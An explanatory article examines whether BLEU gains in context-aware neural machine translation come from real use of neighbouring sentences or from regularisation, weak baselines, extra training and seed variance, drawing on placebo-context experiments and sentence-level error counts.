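# Do Score Gains from Extra Model Inputs Come from the Mechanism Credited for Them?

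## Why does a higher score not show what caused it?

Researchers often try to improve a language model by giving it an added input, which is information beyond what its basic task supplies. A translation system may receive the preceding sentences of a document or a picture of the scene that the sentence describes, and a chatbot may receive passages that a search engine has found. When the model then does better on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a numerical score, the researchers usually explain the rise by the way they intended the model to use the added input. This intended use is called the credited mechanism. The higher score alone doesn't establish that explanation, because it is often compatible with several others.

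Machine translation is the most closely studied case. Until the late 2010s, almost all neural translation systems were sentence-level models, which look for the most probable target sentence given a single source sentence and predict it word by word (Maruf, Saleh and Haffari, *A Survey on Document-level Neural Machine Translation*, 2019). That is enough for many sentences, but not for "It could get tangled in your hair", an example from *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018). The German for "it" can be *er*, *sie* or *es*, depending on the grammatical gender of the antecedent, the noun that the pronoun refers to. Here the antecedent is "a bat", one sentence earlier, and the German word for bat, *Fledermaus*, is feminine, so the correct translation begins with *sie*. But *er* and *es* are equally grammatical, and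 nothing in the English sentence rules them out. A sentence-level model has to guess, and its training data makes *es* the most likely guess. In the data that Müller and colleagues used, "it" lined up with *es* about 33% of the time, with *sie* 8% and with *er* 6%.

A context-aware translation model also receives the neighbouring sentences, which can show what a pronoun refers to. Working this out is called anaphora resolution. *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues, 2018) describes such a model, built for English–Russian film subtitles. Adding the previous sentence as input raised the score on a general test set from 29.46 to 30.14 BLEU, a measure of translation quality. The model also drew on the previous sentence more heavily for "it" than for any other word. When the researchers shuffled the context sentences at test time,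 so that each source sentence came with the wrong neighbour, the score fell to 29.69. They concluded that the model was "not merely better regularized".

That is better evidence than most papers of the period offered, and it does seem to show that this model used its context. It doesn't show that gains of this size generally come from such use. In *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained English–German models whose "context" was a string of words drawn at random from the vocabulary. The sentence-level model scored 28.9 BLEU, a model with the real previous sentence 29.7, and a model with random words 29.9. Random words can't help a model work out what an ambiguous word means, so the gain from adding them can't have come from using context in that way.

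### How earlier sentences enter the model

A neural translation model has an encoder, which turns the source text into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which produces the translation from them. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model assigns high probability to the correct translations in the training data.

The simplest way to add context is to join the previous sentence to the current one, with a marker between them, and feed the result to an ordinary encoder. This single-encoder design needs no new parts, but it makes the input longer and training harder. Kim, Tran and Ney (2019) found in *When and Why is Document-level Context Useful in Neural Machine Translation?* that it took about twice as long to train as their other context-aware models and brought no real improvement.

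The multi-encoder design gives the context an encoder of its own. Let H stand for the encoded current sentence. For each word of that sentence the model computes a weighted average of the context vectors, with more weight on context words that seem relevant; this operation is called attention. Let H′ stand for the result. A gate then mixes the two:

gH′ + (1 − g)H, where g = σ(W[H′; H] + b)

W and b are learned parameters, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The context has little effect when g is near 0 and nearly replaces the current sentence when g is near 1. Voita and colleagues defined their gate the other way round, with a high value giving more weight to the current sentence, so gate values can't be compared across papers without checking which definition each one uses. Other variants mix the context and the current sentence inside the decoder.

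Unless g is exactly zero, H′ changes the decoder's input even when the context sentence contains nothing useful. That change may itself have an effect during training.

### What the scores measure

BLEU, the usual aggregate score in this literature, counts the words and short phrases that a system's output shares with a human reference translation. It runs from 0 to 1, though most papers multiply it by 100. Translation Edit Rate, or TER, counts corrections, so a lower score is better. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines it as the smallest number of edits that would turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a block of words. In the paper's example, the output has "this week" in a different place, "the Saudis" for "Saudi Arabia"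 (two edits), and no "American" before "New York Times". Its TER is four edits divided by thirteen reference words, or 31%, even though it means almost the same thing as the reference.

Applied to the bat, TER charges one edit for *er* in place of *sie*. It would charge the same for a harmless synonym.

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) introduced a newer measure, *COMET*, which uses neural networks trained to predict human judgements of translation quality from the source sentence, the output and the reference together. On English–German systems from a 2019 competition, their best version reached a correlation of 0.427 with human preferences, compared with 0.248 for BLEU, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

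All three reduce a whole test set to one number, and a small change in that number is hard to interpret even before asking what caused it. Popescu-Belis (2019), in *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, remarked that the importance of small BLEU increases "is not entirely clear". *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) measured how often the better-scoring of two systems was also the one that human raters preferred. An advantage of 1.06 BLEU matched the raters' preference about 65% of the time, and an advantage of 2.34 BLEU about 80%, as reliable as 0.56 points of COMET. No BLEU difference reached 90%. The percentages come from one collection of systems and would differ for another, but gains from context are typically around one BLEU point, where agreement with human raters is low.

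### Rival explanations for a gain

Suppose the score has risen and the translations are better. Researchers hope this is because the model uses the context as intended, finding "a bat" in the earlier sentence and choosing *sie* to match the gender of *Fledermaus*. If that were the only cause, the improvement would appear mainly in sentences that need context, and it would disappear in a model that never received the right context.

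A side effect of training could produce the same rise in score. A large network with little training data tends to overfit, meaning that it learns quirks of the training examples, such as one translator's habits, that do not recur in new text. Regularisation is anything in training that limits overfitting. The most common method, dropout, randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any particular combination of them. An added input may have a similar effect, because the context vectors keep disturbing the representation of the current sentence and make its quirks harder to memorise. The benefit would then be spread over all kinds of sentences, with or without pronouns. Kim and colleagues examined the improved translations one by one and conjectured that regularisation was the main cause of the gains they saw.

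They also tested this directly. On English–Italian, with only 227,000 training sentences and dropout of 0.1, adding context raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.5. They then set dropout to 0.3 for both models.

| Training condition (Kim and colleagues) | Sentence-level model, BLEU | With previous sentence, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English–Italian, dropout 0.1 | 31.4 | 32.5 |
| English–Italian, dropout 0.3 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
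| English–German, dropout 0.1 | 28.9 | 30.3 |
| English–German, dropout 0.3 | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| English–German, large training data | 40.2 | 39.9 |

More dropout did about twice as much for the sentence-level model as context had done, and left nothing for context to add.

The higher score in the table could also come from an under-tuned baseline. The baseline is the model without the new feature, and if its makers have not looked for good settings, almost any change may seem to help. This explanation overlaps with the regularisation account, since dropout is a setting, but it is broader because the neglected setting may have nothing to do with overfitting. The clearest demonstration comes from research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Papers on new optimisers had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice.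 In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the learning rate in the usual AdamW recipe could make training up to twice as fast for a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the new optimisers' speed advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

A separate context encoder adds many parameters, but Müller and colleagues point out that only a few predictions depend on context. A higher score might therefore come from the extra capacity improving the other predictions. There is fairly good evidence against this. When Kim and colleagues replaced a six-layer context encoder with bare word vectors, BLEU barely changed, going from 32.7 to 32.5 on English–Italian and from 30.1 to 30.3 on English–German.

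Extra training is harder to rule out as the cause. Context-aware models often start from a finished sentence-level model and then train further, so they get more training than the baseline unless the experimenters also give the baseline the additional steps. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, a context-aware model trained from scratch scored 28.5, below the sentence-level model's 28.9, while the same design with two-stage training scored 29.6. Both context-aware versions received the same context, so the context cannot explain the difference between them. But the number of steps cannot fully explain the gain either, because a version that shared most of its parameters between the two encoders reached 29.3 without a second stage.

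Finally, a higher score can come from luck. Training starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) documents pairs of image classifiers, identical except for the seed, whose accuracy on the test set differed by more than one percentage point. After long training, the seeds that did well on one half of the test data had almost no advantage on the other half. The higher-scoring models were not better; they had been lucky with those particular images.

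Many papers report a significance test, but the usual kind resamples the test sentences to check whether the result would hold for a different selection of them. Voita and colleagues tested their gain this way. Such a test does not show what a second training run would have produced. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when one training recipe was repeated with only the seed changed, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers normally quote. It compares this repetition to measuring one object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length.

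On a small test, chance alone can produce a higher score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-ran models on mathematics competitions. One of these, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by more than three percentage points. Changing only the random seed used to sample a model's answers gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The AIME improvements reported for several small models fell entirely within the spread of scores from the model they were built on.

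More than one of these explanations can be true at once, which is a large part of the difficulty. Müller and colleagues' best model gained 1.2 BLEU on news text (23.0 to 24.2), and its accuracy on a test made only of ambiguous pronouns rose from 44% to 60%. The model very likely became better at pronouns, but this does not show that pronouns produced the 1.2 points, since a model could make both gains for partly separate reasons. Even the pronoun result needs care, because Appicharla, Gain and Pal (2023) found in *A Case Study on Context Encoding* that models trained with random sentences as context could also do well on the same test.

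### What depends on the answer

If the gain comes from finding antecedents, it makes sense to build better context encoders and feed them longer stretches of text. If it comes from regularisation, a researcher can get the same gain by changing one setting, and the elaborate encoders waste computing time. Kim and colleagues thought that the linguistic benefits of context had been "sometimes oversold", and Hochlehnert and colleagues warn more generally that weak evaluation can skew what researchers work on.

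Whether a gain will last also depends on its cause. Overfitting decreases as training data grows, so a gain that came from reducing it should shrink. In the large-data experiment by Kim and colleagues, the context-aware model did score slightly below the one without context. A company that had adopted context because of the small-data result would have ended up with a slower system and no improvement in BLEU. The system might still have translated pronouns better, since correcting a few words barely changes an aggregate score.

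Crediting the wrong mechanism can give users false assurance. For example, an English manual might mention a pump (*die Pumpe*, feminine) and a valve (*das Ventil*, neuter), followed by an instruction to shut "it" off. A developer who has seen BLEU rise by a point may sincerely claim that the translation system now tracks what "it" refers to. If the gain came from regularisation, the German sentences will be a little more fluent, but the pronoun may still direct the reader to the wrong part.

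## What did a sentence-by-sentence study of translation gains find?

One way to find out whether a gain comes from the credited mechanism is to read the translations that improved and check what the context contributed to each. Earlier papers had mostly illustrated the benefit of context with a few chosen examples. Kim and colleagues instead examined the improved sentences in two general test sets, which had not been selected for ambiguous pronouns. They could recognise a use of the context in only 7.5% of those sentences. That percentage is less reliable than it looks, and the study's best evidence is what happened to the gain when the baseline improved.

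### How little of the context the gain needed

The researchers trained English–Italian models on TED talks and English–German models on News Commentary, a collection of articles about current affairs. The German training set, at 329,000 sentences, was somewhat larger than the Italian one, but its documents were shorter, averaging 37 sentences compared with 111. As context, models received only the preceding English sentence, or a marker at the start of a document. Every context-aware model began as a copy of the trained sentence-level model and was then trained further with context.

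The gains depended heavily on where the context entered the model. Scores hardly moved when the model mixed the context into the encoded sentence before the decoder (31.4 to 31.3 BLEU for Italian, 28.9 to 29.1 for German), but they rose by 1.3 and 1.2 points when the decoder could attend to the context directly, alongside the current sentence. Those gains come from a model with a six-layer context encoder. The version with bare word vectors did about as well with 22% fewer parameters, and Kim and colleagues set out to explain its gains of 1.1 and 1.4 BLEU. Its TER also improved, by 1.3 points for Italian and 1.9 for German.

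The smaller model also had no information about the order of the context words. It could represent that "bat" and "dog" occurred in the previous sentence, but not which chased the other. Finding an antecedent often depends on such relations, though not when the sentence has only one candidate noun. This result is therefore evidence against the credited mechanism but doesn't rule it out.

Next they shortened the context. One version kept only named entities, which include people, places, organisations, dates and quantities. A long sentence about the slow recovery from the 2008 recession became "recent years Europe the United States the Great Recession 2008". This filter kept 13% of the context words, yet the German score stayed at 30.3 and the Italian score fell only from 32.5 to 32.3. Other filters, such as dropping the 150 most frequent words, also had little effect on the scores.

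The named-entity result is hard to explain by pronoun resolution. The filter would delete "a bat" from the example in the previous section, as well as the pump and the valve. It replaces a context sentence that has no names with a marker for "empty". A model can't match a pronoun to a noun missing from its input, so the German gain did not depend on ordinary nouns as antecedents. Names can be antecedents, but they also indicate the topic of a text.

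Adding more context helped little. With whole sentences, training became erratic and scores fell sharply as the context grew towards 20 sentences. With filtered context, the Italian score rose slowly until about 15 sentences, and the German score stopped improving after five.

### Reading the improved sentences

Kim and colleagues translated each test set with the sentence-level model and the context-aware model, computed TER for every sentence under both, and kept the sentences where the context-aware model did better. For each of these, a reader with native-level command of Italian or German examined the source, the context, both translations, the attention weights on the context words and the value of the gate. The reader then assigned the improvement to one of three categories. "Coreference" means that two expressions refer to the same thing, such as a pronoun and its antecedent. "Topic-aware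 lexical choice" means that the context helped the model pick a word that suited the subject or style. The reader labelled all other improvements "not interpretable".

| Cause of the improvement (Kim and colleagues) | English–Italian | English–German | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Topic-aware lexical choice | 66 | 33 | 99 |
| Not interpretable | 292 | 1,211 | 1,503 |
| All sentences with better TER | 379 | 1,246 | 1,625 |
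| Share with a recognisable use of context | 23.0% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Sentences in the test set | 1,147 | 2,998 | 4,145 |

The 7.5% combines two very different results. The Italian share is eight times the German share, but German supplied more than three quarters of the improved sentences and so dominates the average. Talks may contain more sentences that depend on the ones around them than news does. A different person judged each language, so the Italian reader may also have been more generous. The published counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

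The paper's three German examples show how much judgement the labels involved. In the coreference example, the previous sentence mentions Trump and the current one contains "the President said". The sentence-level model wrote *so der Präsident*, and the context-aware model wrote *sagte der Präsident*, which matched the reference. Kim and colleagues credit the strong attention on "Trump". But *so der Präsident* is a normal way to attribute a quotation in German, and the subject that *sagte* agrees with is in the same sentence, so the model may not have needed the context.

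The example of topic-aware choice is more convincing. The previous sentence is about officials seizing cocaine, and the current one begins "at simultaneous raids in Italy". The sentence-level model left out the raids. The context-aware model attended to "seized" and "cocaine" and translated "raids" as *Razzien*.

The "not interpretable" example concerns a "contest between public employers". The sentence-level model garbled the sentence and translated "contest" as *Wettkampf*, which suggests sport. The context-aware model got the construction right and used *Wettbewerb*, the usual word for economic competition. Its attention was spread diffusely over the context, and Kim and colleagues saw no clue there. But the previous sentence is about cities that poach each other's officials with attractive conditions, which at least hints that the contest is economic, so another reader might have called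 the word choice topic-aware.

The researchers first suspected regularisation because of the gate values. For most of the improved German sentences, the gate averaged between 0.2 and 0.5, so the context was entering the computation even where it seemed useless. The researchers suggest that the model reserves some of its capacity for the context and therefore overfits less. That may be right, but one would also expect a gate well above zero if the model were using the context in ways the readers did not notice.

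### The gain against a better baseline

In the most important experiment, raising dropout from 0.1 to 0.3 added 2.3 BLEU to the sentence-level model for Italian and 3.4 for German, but only 1.0 and 1.7 to the context-aware model, which ended up scoring slightly lower. Kim and colleagues also built a German system from all the parallel text available for a 2019 translation competition and trained it further on text that came as whole documents. The sentence-level version of this system also scored slightly higher.

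These leads of 0.2 or 0.3 BLEU are too small to show that context does harm. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* estimates that a difference of 0.27 BLEU predicts which system human raters will prefer no better than chance, so the results are best read as ties. For differences as large as the original German gain of 1.4, BLEU agrees with raters about 70% of the time, and for the 3.4 points from dropout, about 85%. Those rates are averages over all kinds of system pairs, and BLEU is more reliable when one system is a modified version of the other, as here, so the original gains were probably real improvements in translation.

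A sentence-level model never receives the previous sentence, so no dropout setting can supply the information that "it" referred to a bat. If the context-aware model's gain had come from such information, that model should have kept its lead when both models improved, but it did not.

This argument has a gap, which concerns topic more than pronouns. The word "raids" is in the sentence being translated, but a weak model may still need the mention of cocaine in the previous sentence to translate it correctly as *Razzien*, while a better-trained model may not. If so, the weak model was using its context, and dropout made that use unnecessary. The experiment therefore shows that a sentence-level model could get the gain in another way, but not that the context went unused. This distinction matters a lot for understanding what the model had learned, though it hardly matters to a developer choosing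 between the two systems.

Dropout of 0.1 was a weak setting for so little data. *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that researchers often reuse settings from earlier experiments because searching for better ones is slow, and that stronger dropout is likely to matter more when data is scarce. *Optimizing Transformer for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports improvements of up to 3 BLEU from adjusting the settings to the amount of data. That is more than twice what context added in either task.

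The gap doesn't always close, however. Li and colleagues also trained on News Commentary, and their best context-aware German model beat the baseline by 0.8 BLEU at dropout rates of both 0.1 and 0.3 (31.0 against 30.2 at 0.3). On Chinese–English, the lead shrank from 1.4 at the lower rate to 0.3 at the higher one. Their German baseline at dropout 0.3 scored about two points below Kim and colleagues', so it may have been easier to improve by any means. Replacing the context with random words produced most of the same gain.

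### What the missing counts would change

A more basic problem with the sentence-by-sentence analysis is that any two translation models translate many sentences differently. Hsu, Currey and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation*, found that about 80% of translations changed when they retrained a model and altered only its random starting values. Some of those changes bring a translation closer to its reference and others take it further away. If the same rate held for Kim and colleagues' German models, about 2,400 of the 2,998 translations would have changed, and the 1,246 that improved would be roughly half of them. The real rate was probably lower, since one model started as a copy of the other, but many of the improved sentences may still have improved by chance.

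Kim and colleagues do not report how many sentences got worse, but their scores imply that some did. Huo, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *Diving Deep into Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, worked on the same two tasks and reported that the reference translations contain about 20,000 words for Italian and 64,000 for German. The Italian improvement of 1.3 TER points therefore means about 260 fewer edits overall. Each of the 379 improved sentences must have needed at least one fewer edit, so the other sentences together must have needed at least about 120 more.

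Chance improvements lower the 7.5% figure because they have no visible connection with the context and so are classed as "not interpretable". If we measure against the net saving instead, the 87 Italian sentences with a recognisable use of context account for at least 87 of the 260 edits saved, or about a third. The 35 German sentences, at one edit each, account for about 3% of a net saving of some 1,200. These figures are rough and may overstate the benefit of context, because a model that guesses between *er*, *sie* and *es* will sometimes correct a pronoun by luck, and nobody counted the pronouns that the context-aware model newly got wrong.

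A third of the Italian gain would be 0.3 or 0.4 BLEU, and the tie at dropout 0.3 is too imprecise to rule out a benefit of that size. The evidence against the credited mechanism is much stronger for German, because the manual counts, the named-entity filter and the dropout experiment gave consistent results.

### Is regularisation the cause?

Kim and colleagues vary in how confidently they state the regularisation account. In their introduction, they say the results "show" that the improvement is mostly regularisation, but in their conclusion they write "we conjecture". Later authors have sometimes cited the stronger version. For example, Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) write in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* that the study "showed" that most improvements come from uses of context that nobody can interpret, such as noise that acts as a regulariser.

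The conjecture is more accurate. The "not interpretable" category holds the gains in which readers found neither of two particular uses of context, and these could have several causes. One possible cause is extra training, since the context-aware models started as copies of the baseline and were then trained further. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the version that mixed in context before the decoder had the same extra training and gained almost nothing. That result also counts slightly against the regularisation account, because if disturbing the sentence representation is enough to prevent overfitting, mixing in context at that point should have helped too.

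The leftover class could also contain real uses of context that the readers weren't looking for. Huo and colleagues found one in the same German news test that a search for antecedents would miss. A headline has no sentence before it, so the empty-context marker identifies it as a headline. Their sentence-level model tended to expand headlines into full sentences, and the context-aware model did so much less. The gain was 4.5 BLEU on headlines and 1.7 on article bodies. Headlines make up 3.9% of that test, or about 120 sentences, so they could explain at most a tenth of the 1,211 uninterpretable German cases.

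Huo and colleagues, including Ney, thought the regularisation account should be taken "with a grain of salt". Their main evidence came from adding 4.8 million German sentences to the training data, paired with English source sentences machine-translated from the German. Regularisation should matter less with so much more data, but the advantage of context grew from 0.5 BLEU (28.4 to 28.9) to 2.2 (33.9 to 36.1). They attributed this to errors in the machine-translated English, such as wrong pronouns, which a model can sometimes compensate for if it also has the neighbouring sentence. The advantage was 1.0 BLEU when a context-aware system produced the English, presumably with fewer such errors.

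That is a serious objection to regularisation as a general explanation of context gains. It is less damaging to Kim and colleagues' result, because their models were given only the English context, while the model in this experiment translated two sentences together and could also use its own translation of the previous sentence. This difference matters for pronouns, because a German pronoun's gender depends on the German noun the model has just used, which an English context sentence indicates only indirectly.

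Other results suggest that context from the English source is less useful than context from the translation. On a corpus of 22.5 million subtitle sentences, Huo and colleagues' models with source-side context scored at most 37.6, against 37.3 without context, while the model that translated both sentences together reached 38.2. They said the lack of gain from source context seemed to support Kim and colleagues' regularisation account. Fernandes and colleagues measured how much more probable a correct translation became when the same model received context. A German model first trained on about 82 million sentence pairs made good use of the previous target sentences but almost none of the source sentences. Kim and colleagues' findings therefore apply to source-side context, and they planned to repeat the analysis with earlier translations as the added input.

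Within that limit, the best-supported finding is that a recognisable use of context rarely improved an ordinary test sentence. The readers found such improvements in 122 of 4,145 sentences, about 3%, and improvements from coreference in only 23, or one sentence in 180. Even if they missed two cases for every one they found, coreference would have improved fewer than 2% of the sentences. An elaborate context encoder could therefore add little, at least as measured by BLEU.

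Kim and colleagues therefore advised researchers to make the sentence-level baseline as strong as they can, with more data or proper regularisation, before adding context. The baseline then already includes the improvements that any regulariser would bring. They thought targeted tests could help at that point, but warned that a large gain on those tests may not carry over to general text. They also doubted that a translation model should become more complicated for the sake of so few sentences. They proposed leaving the translation to a sentence-level system and training a small second model to correct only the errors that depend on context.

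## How can an input raise a score without being used?

Kim and colleagues' regularisation conjecture implies that a context sentence can improve a translation without giving the model any relevant information. The context could do this by acting as noise, a random disturbance that makes the training examples harder to memorise. This effect is easy to derive for a simple model. For translation models, the evidence comes from experiments that replace the real context with placebo inputs, which are meaningless or mismatched texts. These often raise BLEU as much as real context does, but noise may not be the reason.

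### Noise as a penalty on large weights

A linear model predicts a number y from a list of inputs x. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which gives w·x. Suppose a researcher adds a random vector ε to x at each training step. The components of ε have mean zero and variance σ², and they are independent of one another and of the data. The squared error on one example is then

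(y − w·(x + ε))² = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x)(w·ε) + (w·ε)²

To find the expected error, average over the noise. The first term on the right contains no noise and stays as it is. The second averages to zero because ε does. In the third, products of different noise components average to zero, which leaves σ² times the sum of the squared weights, or σ²‖w‖². Therefore

expected squared error = (y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖²

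On average, training on noisy inputs is the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty on large weights.

Suppose a model with one input and one weight is trained on ten examples for which Σxy = 8 and Σx² = 4. Without noise, the best weight is Σxy/Σx² = 8/4 = 2. If noise of variance 0.1 is added to the input, each example adds 0.1w² to the error, or w² in total, and the best weight becomes Σxy/(Σx² + nσ²) = 8/(4 + 1) = 1.6. The noise contains no information about y, but it changes the model's predictions, even on clean inputs.

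Whether the change helps depends on the data. If the true weight is 1.5 and the ten examples happened to exaggerate it, 1.6 is the better estimate. If the true weight is 2.2, the noise makes the estimate worse. With 1,000 examples of the same kind, the penalty is just as strong, and the estimate with noise is still 800/(400 + 100) = 1.6. But the estimate without noise becomes more reliable as data grows, so the penalty has less error to correct, and eventually the noise only makes the model worse.

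Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived an approximate version for neural networks. Training with small amounts of noise is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. In a linear model those derivatives are the weights, so the penalty is the one above. In a neural network the penalty favours smooth functions over ones that bend sharply to pass through individual training examples. This form of the penalty applies to squared error. For cross-entropy, the error that translation models minimise, the squared derivatives are multiplied by additional factors.

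Bishop's derivation applies only loosely to a translation model with a context encoder. It assumes a large data set and small, zero-mean noise added to the inputs. Context vectors need not be small or average to zero, and they enter the network after several layers of processing. Bishop also describes drawing a new random vector each time the network sees an example, whereas a training sentence has the same previous sentence on every pass through the data. A model could even use that previous sentence to identify and memorise the example, which would make overfitting worse. The derivation shows that an irrelevant input can improve a model, but only experiments can show whether context sentences do so in this way.

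### Training on meaningless context

Besides random words, Li and colleagues tried a second placebo, the same sentence for every example. If the gain came from information in the real previous sentence, neither placebo should have produced it. The table gives BLEU scores for the design in which the decoder attends to the context directly.

| Task and dropout rate (Li and colleagues) | No context | Real previous sentence | Random words | Fixed sentence |
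|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, 0.1 | 18.0 | 19.4 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Chinese–English, 0.3 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| French–English, 0.1 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| French–English, 0.3 | 36.9 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| English–German, 0.1 | 28.9 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 |
| English–German, 0.3 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 30.8 |
| English–Russian, 0.1 | 30.3 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| English–Russian, 0.3 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.4 | 31.4 |

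Li and colleagues also tested a design that mixes in the context before the decoder. The two designs give 16 comparisons between real context and random words. Random words scored higher in eight, lower in four and the same in four, and real context never led by more than 0.3 BLEU. Differences this small could come from the random seed, and they report no repeated runs, so the ranking means little. But real context had no visible advantage, which would be surprising if the credited mechanism were the main source of the gain.

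The Russian result is especially relevant because Li and colleagues trained on the same corpus as Voita and colleagues, whose model provided some of the best early evidence for pronoun resolution. At dropout 0.1, the design that mixes in context before the decoder gained 0.6 BLEU from the real previous sentence, close to Voita and colleagues' 0.7, and 0.4 from random words. At dropout 0.3, neither input gave any gain. The dropout 0.1 result shows that a BLEU gain of that size can appear on the same data without any usable context, though it doesn't show that Voita and colleagues' model failed to resolve pronouns.

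Li and colleagues wrote that the gains from context shrink significantly at the higher dropout rate. That is true for Chinese and Russian, but the German gain in the table did not shrink and the French gain rose from 0.3 to 0.6. If context were simply a substitute for dropout, all four gains should have shrunk.

Li and colleagues then switched off the context encoder at test time in their German models trained at dropout 0.3, so that they worked as sentence-level models. The model trained with real context scored 31.0 with or without its context encoder, compared with 30.2 for the ordinary sentence-level model. In the other design, switching off the context encoder raised the score from 30.7 to 31.1. The full gain remained without context at test time, so it must have come from the way context changed the rest of the network during training.

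*Recovering document annotations for sentence-level bitext* (2024) later replicated this finding in part. Its models trained with context translated isolated sentences as well as models trained without it, and sometimes marginally better. Giving the models trained with context that extra input at test time added small but consistent BLEU gains, so the context did contribute something there.

If context helps only by supplying noise, artificial noise should help as much. Li and colleagues removed the context encoder and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the remaining encoder's output. (Researchers who give translation models images have tried a similar control, replacing image features with noise.) At dropout 0.3, the German score rose from 30.2 to 30.9 and the French from 36.9 to 37.4, while Chinese and Russian each gained 0.2. Noise matched or beat real context in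 the design that mixes context in before the decoder, and combining the two did not improve scores further. Li and colleagues did not compare noise with their other design, but their table shows that real context in that design tied with noise for Russian and scored 0.1 higher for the other three language pairs.

Finally, they trained Chinese–English models on samples of 500,000 to 5 million sentence pairs. Random context and artificial noise both helped slightly, but their advantage shrank as the data grew, as expected if both reduce overfitting. The sentence pairs were isolated, with no real context to compare, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit of real context would also shrink with more data.

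### Is "noise generator" the right description?

Li and colleagues concluded that the context encoder acts "more like a noise generator". The fixed sentence is a problem for this description because it never changes, yet it gave the whole gain of 1.5 BLEU on Chinese–English at dropout 0.1. Its encoded vectors vary only through dropout and the gradual changes that training makes to the encoder. Attention weights those vectors differently for each sentence being translated, but the result is a function of that sentence, as if the network had one more layer.

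Dropout inside the context encoder may supply enough noise to explain this. Li and colleagues do not report a test with dropout turned off there and left on elsewhere, so several other explanations remain possible. Extra training could explain the gains, because all their models with a context encoder, whatever the context, were trained in two stages, and the paper includes no sentence-level model with the same extra training. Li and colleagues also don't specify whether the models with artificial noise had a second stage. If they did, extra training could explain those gains too.

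The added parameters and the gate could also explain the gain. Switching off the encoder showed that they were not needed at test time, at least for German, but they could still have made training easier. Even if an experiment showed that the benefit came from regularisation, noise might not be the cause. Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, notes close similarities between training with noise, adding an explicit penalty, stopping training early and choosing a different architecture. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two methods work the same way.

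Rikters and Nakazawa (2021), in *Revisiting Context Choices for Context-aware Machine Translation*, trained models on empty context. They used about 220,000 sentence pairs of Japanese and English conversation and trained each model with three random seeds. Their models add a second encoder and a second attention block in the decoder.

| Context (Rikters and Nakazawa) | Japanese–English, BLEU | English–Japanese, BLEU |
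|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary model | 12.35 | 11.86 |
| Empty lines | 15.31 | 14.00 |
| Random sentences from another corpus | 16.56 | 14.43 |
| Random sentences from the same corpus | 17.65 | 15.18 |
| Up to three real previous sentences | 17.96 | 15.26 |

For Japanese–English, real context gained 5.6 BLEU over the ordinary model. Empty lines produced more than half of that gain, and random sentences from the same corpus produced nearly all the rest. Real context added only the last 0.3 BLEU, well within the margin of error. Rikters and Nakazawa attribute the gain from empty lines to the larger architecture and suggest that random sentences help the model adapt to the style of the corpus. They also suggest that the model treats the empty input as noise, but an empty line varies even less than a fixed sentence.

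The paper's ordinary model was probably weak. A gain of three BLEU from blank input is suspiciously large, and the paper gives no sign that dropout was tuned for such a small data set. An ordinary model also trained on about 13 million sentence pairs from other sources scored 18.44 BLEU on Japanese–English, higher than every model with context.

Rikters and Nakazawa still argue that correct context matters, citing human judgements. Five evaluators compared 400 Japanese–English translations from the model with real context and the model with empty lines. They preferred the model with real context in 131 cases and the one with empty lines in 48. This shows that giving the second encoder real text improved the translations, but not that the text had to be the correct context. The human evaluation did not include the comparison that could have shown this, between real context and random sentences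 from the same corpus.

### Later support and dissent

Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2024), in *A Case Study on Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation with Multi-Task Learning*, reached a conclusion similar to that of Li and colleagues with a different test. In their German–English model, an encoder reads the context, one decoder learns to reproduce the current German sentence from that context, and a second decoder translates the sentence. They reasoned that the first decoder would fail if the context encoder produced only noise, and it did fail, scoring between 1.2 and 4.9 BLEU. They concluded that the encoder could not encode the context adequately, although they also suspected that the training texts contained little that depended on context.

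The test was too hard to support the first conclusion. A reader who perfectly understood a sentence about a bat could not predict that the next one would be "It could get tangled in your hair", so an excellent context encoder would also have produced a score near zero.

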